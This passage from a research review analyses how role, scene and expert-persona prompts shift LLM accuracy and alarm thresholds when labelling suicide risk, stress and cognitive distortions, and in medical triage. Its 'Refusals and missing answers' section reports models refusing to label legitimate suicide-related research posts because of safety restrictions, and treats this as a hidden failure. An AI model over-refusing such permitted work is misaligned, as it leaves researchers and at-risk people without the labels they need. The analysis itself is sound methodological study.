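| ChatGLM2-6B | Hybrid | +11.2 | +10.2 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| GLM-130B | Role | −1.2 | −4.6 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| GLM-130B | Scene | −2.4 | −4.0 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| GLM-130B | Hybrid | +2.0 | −9.2 | +0.45 | +0.01 |
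| GPT-3.5 | Role | +9.8 | +3.4 | +0.48 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | Scene | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hybrid | +5.0 | +2.4 | +0.17 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4 | Role | +2.2 | +2.2 | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4 | Scene | +2.6 | −3.0 | +0.35 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4 | Hybrid | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.22 | −0.14 |

The two largest F1 gains in the experiment, 4.9 and 5.7 points for ChatGLM2-6B, came with a slightly worse ability to tell high-risk posts from others. The scene led the model to flag about 21 more posts, 10 of which were high-risk. Picking 21 of its unflagged posts at random would have found about nine high-risk ones. A lower threshold may still be useful for a model that had been missing 78 of 124 high-risk posts, but an instruction to flag doubtful cases might have had the same effect.

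The hybrid prompt for GLM-130B is the clearest case of a framing that reduced noise rather than changing the model's caution. With it, the model made 9 fewer false alarms and caught 2 more true cases, with almost no change in its threshold. All three framings raised d′ for the GPT models, though the scene framing raised it only slightly for GPT-3.5.

These figures are rough. The inputs are averages over runs at different temperatures, and the d′ of an average differs slightly from the average of the d′ values. The z scale also stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so about four fifths of GPT-4's gain in d′ with the scene comes from catching 2.6 more posts. GPT-4 flagged 206 posts with each prompt, even though c fell slightly. At these rates, the standard error of each GPT model's d′ from 250 posts is about 0.2 to 0.3, although comparing prompts on the same posts removes some of that error.

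Researchers have found the same ambiguity in other tasks. Dong and colleagues compare two small models on a benchmark where an AI agent must decide whether to use a tool. The models' balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely uses the tool even when it should, and the other uses it on most examples. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that grades building damage from images, reports d′ and c because ordinary metrics cannot distinguish a model that has learned something from one that flags everything more readily. It defines a pure threshold shift as one where c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ does not. ChatGLM2-6B's changes with the scene and hybrid framings both fit that definition, although 250 posts are too few to support a tolerance as fine as 0.10.

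There is also evidence that a sentence in the prompt mainly moves the threshold. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, testing each model before and after its training as an assistant. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved the threshold (c) by 0.78 on average and sensitivity (d′) by 0.16. Adding a sentence about how common AI texts were moved c by 0.42 and d′ by 0.13. Laubrock concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and the prompt together. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) similarly finds that the template around a question affects a model's raw output scores more than the question does.

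The suicide risk results fit this pattern less well. Across the 12 comparisons, the mean absolute change with framing was 0.19 in d′ and 0.14 in c. One reason may be that a stated base rate explicitly favours one label, while a role or scene does not. Another possible reason is that much of the change in d′ is noise.

The thresholds also can't be assumed to hold for other posts. As Dong and colleagues point out, a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. Here the low-risk posts come from people in distress, so a c of −1.1 does not show how often GPT-4 would flag ordinary posts. The value of c also reflects any preference for one answer word over another. Reversing the question ("Is this post low-risk?") would help separate such a preference from real caution, but Qi and colleagues did not try this.

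### How much 250 posts can settle

Qi and colleagues report a spread for each score, such as 73.39 ± 1.37 for GPT-4 with the scene prompt. The spread is the standard deviation over five runs on the same posts. For every model except GLM-130B, the temperature differed between runs, so the spread combines the randomness of the output with the effect of temperature. GPT-4's F1 with the scene prompt was 75.16% at a temperature of 0.3 and 71.52% at 0.9, a gap more than twice as large as the one between its best and worst framings.

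Scores also vary by chance with the choice of posts, which the spread does not capture. Another 250 posts from the same blog would include different borderline cases and give different scores. The standard error of accuracy from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of posts. With p = 0.63 and n = 250, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 points in each direction. Repeating the runs does not reduce this error, because the posts stay the same.

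The t-tests in the paper have the same limitation, because they assess only whether a gap would persist in new runs on the same posts. For the 1.67-point gap between GPT-4's scene and basic prompts, the test gave p = 0.094, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because the researchers compared the best framing with the worst, and four prompts allow six such pairs. The limitation is clearer in the paper's comparison of BERT, an older language model, with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Their F1 scores differ by 4.3 points, and the test gives t = 53.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence, but their accuracies differ by only nine posts out of 250.

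A better test would use the fact that both prompts label the same posts. Most posts are easy or hard under either prompt and say nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test ignores them and counts only the posts where one prompt is right and the other wrong. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare prompts, some with a persona, on the same 164 programming problems. If a framing corrects g posts that the basic prompt got wrong and spoils l posts that it got right, the statistic is:

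χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l)

If there is no real difference between the two prompts, each changed post is equally likely to count for either one, like a coin toss. A test statistic above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. When few posts change, researchers calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead of using this threshold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, uses a cut-off of 25 changed items.

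On average, GPT-4 gave about six more correct labels with the scene prompt than with the basic prompt. The paper does not report how many labels changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, and both counts are needed to tell whether the difference is statistically significant.

| Posts corrected | Posts spoiled | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
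| 13 | 7 | 0.26 |

The gain would be significant only if the scene turned no correct labels into wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the role changed at least 13 labels, correcting about 10 and making 3 wrong. Even if it changed no others, p would be 0.09. The evidence for higher recall is stronger, since 10 corrections and no new errors among the high-risk posts would give p = 0.002. But recall also rises when a model flags more posts, so this result alone would not show that the model had become better at telling high-risk posts from others. To run the test, the researchers would need one label per post and prompt, such as the majority label over the five runs.

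Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for how many items such a comparison needs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in accuracy, σ² is the share of items on which exactly one prompt is right, minus δ², and the two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 2.24 points with the scene. If the two prompts differed in correctness on one post in ten, detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,560 posts, six times the size of the test set. Outside mental health, Kotawala applied the same standard to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were too small to detect reliably with that many questions.

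### Choosing the best of several prompts

Trying all four prompts and reporting only the highest score overstates how well the winning prompt will do on new posts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) explains that each measured score is partly luck, and the highest one probably had more good luck than the others. That luck does not repeat on new posts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even though nobody has trained the model on the test posts.

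According to Hu and Tang (2026) in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, if four prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be 1.03 standard deviations too high on average. When prompts are tested on the same posts, the error they share cancels out, leaving only the error specific to each prompt. Suppose again that for any two prompts, one is right and the other wrong on one post in ten. The prompt-specific error then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points of accuracy, so the winner would look 1.5 points better than it is. The gap between the best and worst of four equally good prompts would average 2.9 points, which is more than the 2.2 points between GPT-4's highest and lowest accuracies.

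This calculation assumes each score comes from one run. Averaging five runs removes some of the random variation, so the real figures should be somewhat lower, but four equivalent prompts could still produce a span about as large as the one observed.

Hu and Tang also measured how much selection inflates scores. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. In the first round, the gain on the items used for selection exceeded the gain on separate test items by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection items, 3.2 points with 64 and only 0.1 with 256. Reusing the same items in later rounds increased the inflation. By the end, the selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Choosing once among four prompts on 250 posts should therefore inflate the score only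 slightly. But the supposed benefits of framing are also only a few points, and a researcher who keeps adjusting the wording on the same posts is doing something closer to the repeated rounds.

Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the labelled texts into three parts. Researchers develop prompts freely on 10–20% of them, compare a fixed list of candidates on 40–60%, and score the best one once on the remaining 20–30%. With only 250 posts, the last part would contain 50 to 75, and the accuracy measured on it would have a standard error of 6 or 7 points. Qi and colleagues could have avoided this small final sample by choosing the framing on the 999 training posts, which their zero-shot prompts did not use, and keeping all 250 test posts for the final score. Instead, they picked each model's two best framings by zero-shot F1 and used them in the tests with examples.

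### Does the psychologist role make a model over-vigilant?

Qi and colleagues based their suggestion of "hyper-vigilant" answers on some of GPT-4's labels for cognitive distortions. In one post, GPT-4 correctly identified a "mental filter", the habit of dwelling on negative details, but added three distortions that the text did not support. The prompt behind these answers did not mention a psychologist, so a psychologist role can't have caused the extra labels.

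Dividing recall by precision in the score table gives the number of distortions a model reported for each one the annotators marked. This ratio should rise if the role makes models over-vigilant.

| Model | Basic | Role | Scene | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

It fell in all three models. GPT-4 over-reported heavily, most of all with the basic prompt, and adding the role barely changed its precision (17.1% to 17.3%) or recall (59.7% to 57.5%). With the prompt behind the published examples, it assigned only about 1.1 times as many labels as the annotators did. Many of those labels were still in the wrong place, and only 38% were correct.

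The few-shot results don't support the hypothesis either. With two examples per category, GPT-4's ratio was 1.2 for the hybrid and 1.1 for the basic prompt. With five examples it was 1.8 for both, and with definitions and typical cases it was slightly lower for the hybrid. The comparison with definitions, cases and two examples together does favour the hypothesis, with a ratio of 1.7 for the hybrid and 1.1 for the basic prompt. But the precision and recall for that basic prompt match another prompt's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error in the table.

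The suicide risk results give slightly more support to the idea that the role makes models more cautious. The role made GPT-3.5 flag 13 more posts and GPT-4 four more, but GLM-130B flagged six fewer. When GPT-4 already had the scene, adding the role produced about five more false alarms and no more correct flags, as over-vigilance would. Any effect of the role on caution therefore depends on the model and the task, and medical triage experiments are better suited to detecting it.

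### Prompt sensitivity in other tasks

Researchers found that wording had large effects well before anyone carefully compared psychologist prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts that contained examples, but not their meaning. The accuracy of one Llama 2 model varied by up to 76 points. A format's success with one model only weakly predicted its success with another, much like the framings in the two mental health studies. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of this literature, cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for a larger Llama 2 model, which scored 9% with its worst prompt.

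Scores that low could mean that the model misjudged the content or only that it answered in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option. The researchers instead let the model answer freely and had a second model judge whether the answer matched the correct one. On a set of school science questions, this reduced the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates from 0.28 to 0.005. The models' rankings also became much more stable.

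This objection probably applies to GPT-3.5's below-chance score on suicidal thoughts in *Mental-LLM*, but it explains little in the suicide risk table, at least for the three larger models. Their precision matches the recovered counts, so nearly every error on a low-risk post was an explicit "high-risk" label, not an unreadable answer.

Wording had some effect even under the more forgiving scoring. Human annotators checked the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, and gave 73% of the questions the same verdict under all 12 templates. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, which matters when each answer concerns a person.

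Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much greater instability on tasks that require judgement. They asked five models to rate texts such as chatbot replies and summaries, using five wordings of each request that human annotators considered equivalent. Repeating one prompt at a temperature near zero gave a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.26 to 0.39 for yes-or-no questions about a conversation, such as whether a reply was understandable. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Some wordings differed in whether they included a role or context, but neither feature consistently raised agreement.

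The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues used questions with correct answers that a judge can look up, and Subasic and colleagues also found that checking an answer against evidence was more stable than rating its quality. Labelling stress or suicide risk is closer to rating quality. Human labellers often disagree on such labels too, as they did on Dreaddit, and a small change in wording is more likely to change the answer for a borderline post. The instability that Subasic and colleagues found is therefore probably the better guide, although they measured agreement between prompts, not accuracy on clinical labels.

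Changed labels can also distort research that uses them. A psychologist might have an LLM label thousands of posts and then test whether high-risk posts are more common among students than among other users. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts for each task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses of this kind. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels in about 31% of cases for the best models and about half for small models.

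Prompt choice explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk, while the task explained 21%, so no style of prompt protects against wrong conclusions on average. Still, by choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant effect. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt before labelling and report every combination they tried.

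## Comparisons of large and small models

Model size may explain why a framing helps one model and hurts another. A large model has more clinical knowledge that a role prompt could elicit, but it may also need the role less. In *Mental-LLM*, size did not predict the result well, since performance rose for one model with 7 billion parameters and fell for another of the same size. Greater size could make labels more accurate and less dependent on prompt wording, but accuracy can improve without that dependence decreasing.

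### An expert persona on four models

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They tested two large commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024. They drew 200 random samples from each of five datasets: Dreaddit, SDCNL, CSSRS-Suicide and two emotion-recognition datasets, EmoBench and GoEmotions. The task in EmoBench is to infer what someone in a short scenario would feel, and in GoEmotions it is to identify the emotion in a Reddit post.

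The baseline prompt contained the text, the list of labels and the required answer format. The persona described the model as an expert system with "a highly sensitive and empathetic approach". For the mental health datasets, it added that the system was skilled at identifying signs of anxiety, depression and stress. The persona therefore suggested what to look for as well as assigning a role.

The table gives the change in macro-F1 when the researchers added the persona to the baseline, in percentage points.

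| Model | EmoBench | GoEmotions | Dreaddit | SDCNL | CSSRS-Suicide | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +8.6 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.6 | +4.0 | +10.7 | −3.2 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | +1.0 | −2.4 | −10.9 | +1.8 | +8.7 | −0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.2 | +6.2 | −15.0 | +2.8 | +3.9 | −0.2 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that the persona improved the two large models, GPT-4o and Gemini, consistently and the two small ones, Mistral and Qwen2, inconsistently. But the large models' higher average gain comes entirely from Dreaddit. On the other four datasets, Mistral gained an average of 3.5 points, Qwen2 2.3, GPT-4o 2.2 and Gemini 0.8. The large models weren't more consistent in direction either. The persona raised scores on four of the five datasets for GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral, and on three for Qwen2.

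Gemini's gain on Dreaddit is also doubtful. Its baseline F1 is 0.40 in the paper's results table but 0.50 in the bar chart, and the text reports no significant change. If the chart is right, Gemini's average F1 gain over the five datasets is about 0.7 points rather than 2.8. Its average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, the same as Mistral's.

The small models' losses on Dreaddit look more like a change in the threshold for flagging stress than a loss of understanding. With the persona, Mistral's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, but its macro-F1 fell much further, from 0.63 to 0.48. With two classes of nearly equal size, this gap means the model is giving most posts the same label. By a rough calculation, Mistral gave its favoured label to nearly three quarters of the posts at baseline and about nine tenths with the persona. The scores don't show which label it favoured, but "stress" is more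 likely because the persona told the model that it was good at finding signs of stress.

On CSSRS-Suicide, all four models gained in F1, although Gemini's accuracy fell slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the persona helps most when the differences between labels are subtle, and recommend an expert persona for predicting suicide risk. But the baseline on this dataset was very weak. GPT-4o placed 59 of 200 users at the right level, whereas always answering "ideation" would have been right for about a third, based on that label's share of the full dataset. The persona added only six or seven correct answers. Macro-F1 magnifies such changes because some of the five levels have few users.

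### Adding a task instruction

The researchers also tested three styles of task instruction, with and without the persona. They had GPT-4o write a "clear and direct" version in simple language, an "emotionally descriptive" one in vivid language, and a "technical and analytical" one in professional vocabulary. For CSSRS-Suicide, the clear instruction is to focus on the writer's mental state and choose the matching level on the "suicide severity scale", whereas the persona does not mention suicide.

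GPT-4o's results on CSSRS-Suicide are a good test of the recommendation to use a persona for suicide risk.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.295 | 0.20 |
| Persona | 0.339 | 0.29 |
| Clear instruction | 0.400 | 0.36 |
| Persona and clear instruction | 0.365 | 0.33 |

The persona alone added 8.6 points of F1, and the clear instruction alone added 16.0. Together they added 13.3, so adding the persona to a prompt that already had the instruction lowered F1 by 2.7 points. If the effects were independent, the two together would have added 24.6 points. The interaction is therefore −11.3 points, far larger than any between the role and scene sentences in the Chinese experiment.

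The same happened with the other two instructions. The persona lowered GPT-4o's F1 by 2.1 points when the instruction was emotional and by 1.5 when it was technical. These losses are too small to establish that the persona does harm. With the clear instruction, for instance, adding the persona led to 7 fewer correct answers out of 200. But the persona no longer helped with any of the three instructions. Its gain over the baseline may have come from telling the model that the text concerned mental health, which a proper instruction does better. Labels such as "supportive" and "indicator" are hard to interpret without knowing that they belong to a scale of suicide severity.

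The next table extends the comparison to all four models. It gives the change in macro-F1 from adding the persona, averaged over the three mental health datasets.

| Model | No instruction | Clear | Emotional | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.5 | −0.1 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +3.1 | +1.2 | −3.0 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.8 | −2.9 | +2.1 | −1.2 |

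When the prompt included an instruction, adding the persona raised the score in 18 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and instruction, lowered it in 17 and left it unchanged in one. The large models did somewhat better than the small ones across the whole table, but again only because of Dreaddit. On SDCNL and CSSRS-Suicide, averaged over all four columns, the persona's effect was +1.1 points for Mistral, +0.8 for GPT-4o, +0.2 for Qwen2 and −1.6 for Gemini. Gemini also had the two largest losses on those datasets, both on SDCNL, where the persona lowered its score by 9.6 points with the clear instruction and 11.1 with the emotional one.

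Some of the published scores may be unreliable. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain in the "emotional" column comes from 11.5 points on Dreaddit, where its starting score (accuracy 0.5850, F1 0.5036) is identical to two of Gemini's scores. Such a match would require nearly identical patterns of errors or a copying mistake. On EmoBench, each model has the same two numbers for accuracy and F1 with the technical instruction as with the clear one, but swapped. The paper relies on those entries for its claim that technical language raised both models' scores by more than 5 points, but its bar chart shows gains of about 2 points.

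The instructions had stronger effects than the persona, and these didn't depend consistently on model size either. The emotional version raised F1 on CSSRS-Suicide by 18.4 points for GPT-4o and 10.6 for Gemini, but changed the small models' scores by less than 2 points. On Dreaddit, it lowered Qwen2's score by 28 points, Mistral's by 16 and GPT-4o's by nearly 13, and the larger changes there were mostly in the small models.

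### Refusals and missing answers

Kim and colleagues left out Meta's Llama models because the models' safety restrictions interfered with content about suicide. That was reasonable for a comparison of accuracy, but it left out a result that matters in practice. A model that refuses to label a post about suicide has failed at the task, and it may refuse the posts that most need a label.

Hanafi, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, also report that many providers' safeguards made performance hard to measure, because the models tended not to respond to sensitive queries. Some researchers avoid this problem by switching the safeguards off. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, disabled Gemini's safety filters before testing how well it graded suicide risk. Their Gemini scores were therefore not measured under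 the conditions of a service that leaves the filters on.

Leaving refusals out of the score can hide a serious failure. If a model declines to answer on ten of 20 high-risk posts and correctly flags eight of the other ten, its recall is 80% on the high-risk posts it answered but 40% on all of them. Counting each refusal as a miss would be appropriate for an automatic system. A service that passes unanswered posts to a person could instead count them as extra work for the reviewers.

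Missing answers also seem to affect the published comparison of personas. GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.3385 on CSSRS-Suicide isn't possible if all 200 users were counted, and the largest number of answers that could produce it is 195. At least five users are therefore missing from that score, whether because of refusals, unreadable answers or technical failures. The baseline score of 0.2950 is possible with all 200. A framing can change how many posts receive a usable label as well as which labels they receive, and a fair comparison would report both.

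### Models of the same size with different best framings

If size determined which framing works best, models of equal size should perform best with the same one. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned three Chinese models with 7 billion parameters each to recognise cognitive distortions, and tested them with the role, scene and hybrid prompts. All three derive from Meta's Llama 2, and the researchers trained them with the same settings for five passes through the data.

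Each of the three models did best with a different framing. Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B did best with the role framing, with a micro-F1 of 72.96%. The other two did best with the scene framing (72.49%) and the hybrid framing (66.93%). All three had the same size, original base model and fine-tuning data, so these factors can't explain why the best framing varied. The models differed only in the extra training they had received in Chinese and in following instructions.

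Chance could also explain the result. If the three framings were equally good and each model's best framing were random, the three models would have three different winners 22% of the time (6 of 27 cases) and the same winner 11% of the time. The split is therefore weak evidence that the best framing really differs by model, and it doesn't support using a particular framing for models of about 7 billion parameters.

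It also shows that no single prompt wording is best for all fine-tuned models. A team that fine-tunes a new model can't assume that the best framing for another model of the same size and family will also be best for theirs.

### Whether larger models are more accurate

Larger models tend to be more accurate when researchers compare a wide enough range of sizes. Krishnan and colleagues describe the widest such comparison, *Evaluating the effect of mental health finetuning* by Mark Kalinich and colleagues (2026). It covers 127 open-weight models from three families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. The models did three tasks, including detecting suicidal thoughts, on artificial texts that psychiatrists had reviewed.

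In tests by Kalinich and colleagues, newer generations, larger models and models with general training in following instructions did better. Versions specially trained on mental health, medical or safety material had no reliable advantage over the models they were based on. The tests used a fixed prompt, so the results concern only accuracy. The best model's labels could still change a good deal if the prompt were reworded.

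Krishnan and colleagues themselves found a much weaker effect of model size. They gave a range of models the same clinical rubric prompt, which defines four levels of suicide risk, and compared the answers with a psychiatrist's labels on 516 Reddit posts. GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.509, and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, had 0.489. The smaller model did better at separating the two higher risk levels from the two lower ones, with a high-risk F1 of 0.748 against 0.724. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model by its maker's standards, had the highest macro-F1 (0.562), ahead of the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 (0.520). With 516 posts, the uncertainty in each macro-F1 is about 0.04 either way, so most of these differences may be due to chance.

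The two sets of results are compatible if the task requires a minimum level of ability. Krishnan and colleagues argue that much of the variation across models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters comes from whether a model reaches this level, and that every model they tested was already above it. The format failures of ChatGLM2-6B and of the smallest models in *Menta* fit this account. Making such models larger first helps them produce answers that a program can read.

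Smaller models with newer training can outperform larger ones. Hanafi and colleagues compared 33 models, from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, on social media posts and psychiatry exam questions. On the exam questions, recent models generally beat larger, older ones, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest score, 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters that was more accurate on stress and depression than models with 13 billion.

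*Beyond Scale* calls small models "comparable to GPT-4", but its results do not support this. Jia and colleagues report an average macro-F1 of 0.64 for five small models on yes-or-no tasks and 0.66 for the large ones. The "large" group consists of GPT-4, FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters) and Alpaca (7 billion), and the two weaker models lower its average. GPT-4 alone averaged 0.76 over the four yes-or-no tasks, while the best small model, Phi-3.5, averaged 0.69.

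Even that comparison is uncertain, because Jia and colleagues did not run the large models themselves and credit their scores to earlier work, chiefly *Mental-LLM*. They list a macro-F1 of 0.80 for GPT-4 on suicidal thoughts, whereas *Mental-LLM* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.644 with the basic prompt and only slightly more with the hybrid. The two classes in that dataset are almost equal in size, so a macro-F1 of 0.80 is incompatible with a balanced accuracy near 0.65. This problem doesn't affect the scores of the five small models, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 on the yes-or-no tasks and from 0.25 to 0.40 on the severity scales, where GPT-4's listed scores were also below 0.50.

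### Whether larger models respond less to framing

The Chinese suicide risk experiment gives some support to the idea that framing matters less as models improve. High-risk F1 differed between the best and worst of the four zero-shot prompts by 7.6 points for ChatGLM2-6B, 2.8 for GLM-130B, 3.2 for GPT-3.5 and 1.7 for GPT-4. Kim and colleagues' results show little sign of an effect of size once Dreaddit is excluded. The average absolute change in F1 from the persona alone is then 3.5 points for Mistral, 3.5 for Qwen2, 2.4 for Gemini and 3.1 for GPT-4o, compared with 5.8, 5.0, 4.1 and 2.6 when Dreaddit is included.

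A small change in a model's score is also poor evidence that its labels are stable, because newly correct and newly wrong labels cancel out. To illustrate this with the signal detection model from the previous section, suppose half the posts are high-risk and a framing raises two models' alarm thresholds by 0.5 from the midpoint, making both more cautious about raising an alarm.

| | Weak model (d′ = 0.5) | Strong model (d′ = 2) |
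|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy before | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy after | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Posts whose label changes | 19% | 12% |

The weak model's score hardly changes, although almost a fifth of its labels do. Fewer of the strong model's labels change, but its accuracy falls more because more of its original labels were right. Comparing scores alone would make the weak model look more stable than the strong one.

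Something like this happened with cognitive distortions, where the scene sentence barely changed GPT-4's micro-F1 but made the model find far fewer of the marked distortions. To test whether larger models label more consistently, researchers would need to count how many labels change between prompts. They would also need several sizes of one model family, since GPT-4o and Mistral-7B differ in developer and training data as well as size. Experiments on the role sentence in clinical decisions have at least covered medical models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

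Hanafi and colleagues found that prompt structure strongly affected the accuracy of both large and small models. They used four prompts for yes-or-no questions. Two told the model to act as a psychologist and asked a short question. The other two were divided into a task, guidelines and the post, and the guidelines said to answer only yes or no and to choose the more likely label in unclear cases. Moving from the first short prompt to a more structured one raised the accuracy of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters and uses 39 billion at a time, by over 20%. Gemma 7B had a similar gain.

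These gains are weak evidence about the effect of the psychologist role, because only one of the four versions omits it, and that version also changes the question from whether the writer is depressed to whether the writer shows "clear symptoms of depression". The researchers designed the structured prompts partly to reduce answers that a program couldn't read, so some of the improvement may be in the format of the answers rather than the models' judgement.

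They had also planned to use CSSRS-Suicide, but dropped it because some users had one post and others had more than a hundred. The longest histories did not fit into the memory of many of the smaller models, and using only one post per user made the results much worse. Kim and colleagues found their largest persona gains on this dataset. Comparing model sizes on it may partly measure how well each model handles long texts.

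Recent models are still sensitive to the surrounding text. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (2026), Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues inserted 400 statements, some with suicidal thoughts and some without, into transcripts of therapy and artificial conversations after 0 to 200 turns. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

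The larger and newer models were more accurate, but the F1 of every model family fell as the conversation before the statement grew longer. The clinicians' average was 0.86 both with no earlier conversation and after 200 turns, though eight of the nine commercial models still did better at 200 turns. The researchers tested the 12 best models on up to 1,500 turns and found that the content of the conversation mattered as well as its length. Repeating the instructions raised these models' F1 in therapy conversations by a median of 0.12, which recovered 89% of the loss.

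A long conversation influences a model much more than one sentence about a role or a scene, so these results don't predict how much a framing would change the same models' labels. They do show that a model can be more accurate than clinicians and still label the same statement differently when the surrounding text changes.

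## Experiments on the role sentence in clinical decisions

Kim and colleagues' persona both assigned a role and described the symptoms to look for, so it is unclear which changed the labels. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *The Persona Paradox*, changing only the sentence "You are a ..." in the prompt. Their main task was medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

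### Emergency roles on emergency and routine cases

The researchers tested five medical models: four from the HuatuoGPT-o1 series, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and Google's MedGemma, with 27 billion. Each model read a patient's details and chose one of three letters, which stood for staying home, seeking routine care and seeking emergency care. Most of the cases (1,466) came from emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The other 201 were less urgent and came from routine care.

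The medical roles were an emergency physician and an emergency nurse. Two more versions described the physician as "bold" or "cautious". For comparison, the models also ran as a "helpful assistant" and with no role sentence.

The emergency roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points. On the routine cases, the same roles often lowered it, by about 10 points. (The paper's abstract calls the losses "comparable" to the gains, but its results section gives the smaller figure.)

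Abdullahi and colleagues report that the gains and losses largely cancelled when they pooled all cases, leaving a modest improvement. A simple average over patients would not produce this result, because emergency cases make up 88% of the total, and a gain of 20 points on them with a loss of 10 on the rest would average to a gain of about 16. The result could be explained if the two settings were weighted equally, or if the typical gain was much smaller than the largest one.

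The researchers conclude that a role suited to emergencies misleads a model on routine cases. They did not test a role better matched to those cases, such as a family doctor, so it is unclear whether one would have avoided the losses or whether any medical role would have caused them.

In triage, the models read notes on symptoms, vital signs and medical history instead of social media posts, and none of the roles was a psychologist, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to psychological labelling. But averages can hide opposite effects there too. A suicide risk classifier may receive both crisis messages and everyday venting, and a role could improve its labels on one kind of text and worsen them on the other while barely changing its overall score.

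### Over-triage and under-triage

Over-triage means labelling a minor problem as urgent, which fills emergency departments with people who could have waited. Under-triage means labelling a serious problem as less urgent than it is, which can delay treatment for a condition such as a stroke. In suicide risk labelling, the corresponding errors are false alarms and misses.

The medical roles made the models label more patients as emergencies, with the share rising by up to 21 percentage points in HuatuoGPT-7B. A lower threshold for choosing that label could by itself raise accuracy on emergency cases and reduce it on routine ones. The table shows this for a hypothetical model whose ability to tell the two apart stays the same (d′ = 1.8) when a role lowers its threshold.

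| | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labelled as emergencies | 60% | 80% |
| Routine cases labelled as emergencies | 6% | 17% |

This model gains 20 points on emergencies and loses 11 on routine cases, which is close to the pattern in the study, but it gets no better at telling the two groups apart. Abdullahi and colleagues did not report d′, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

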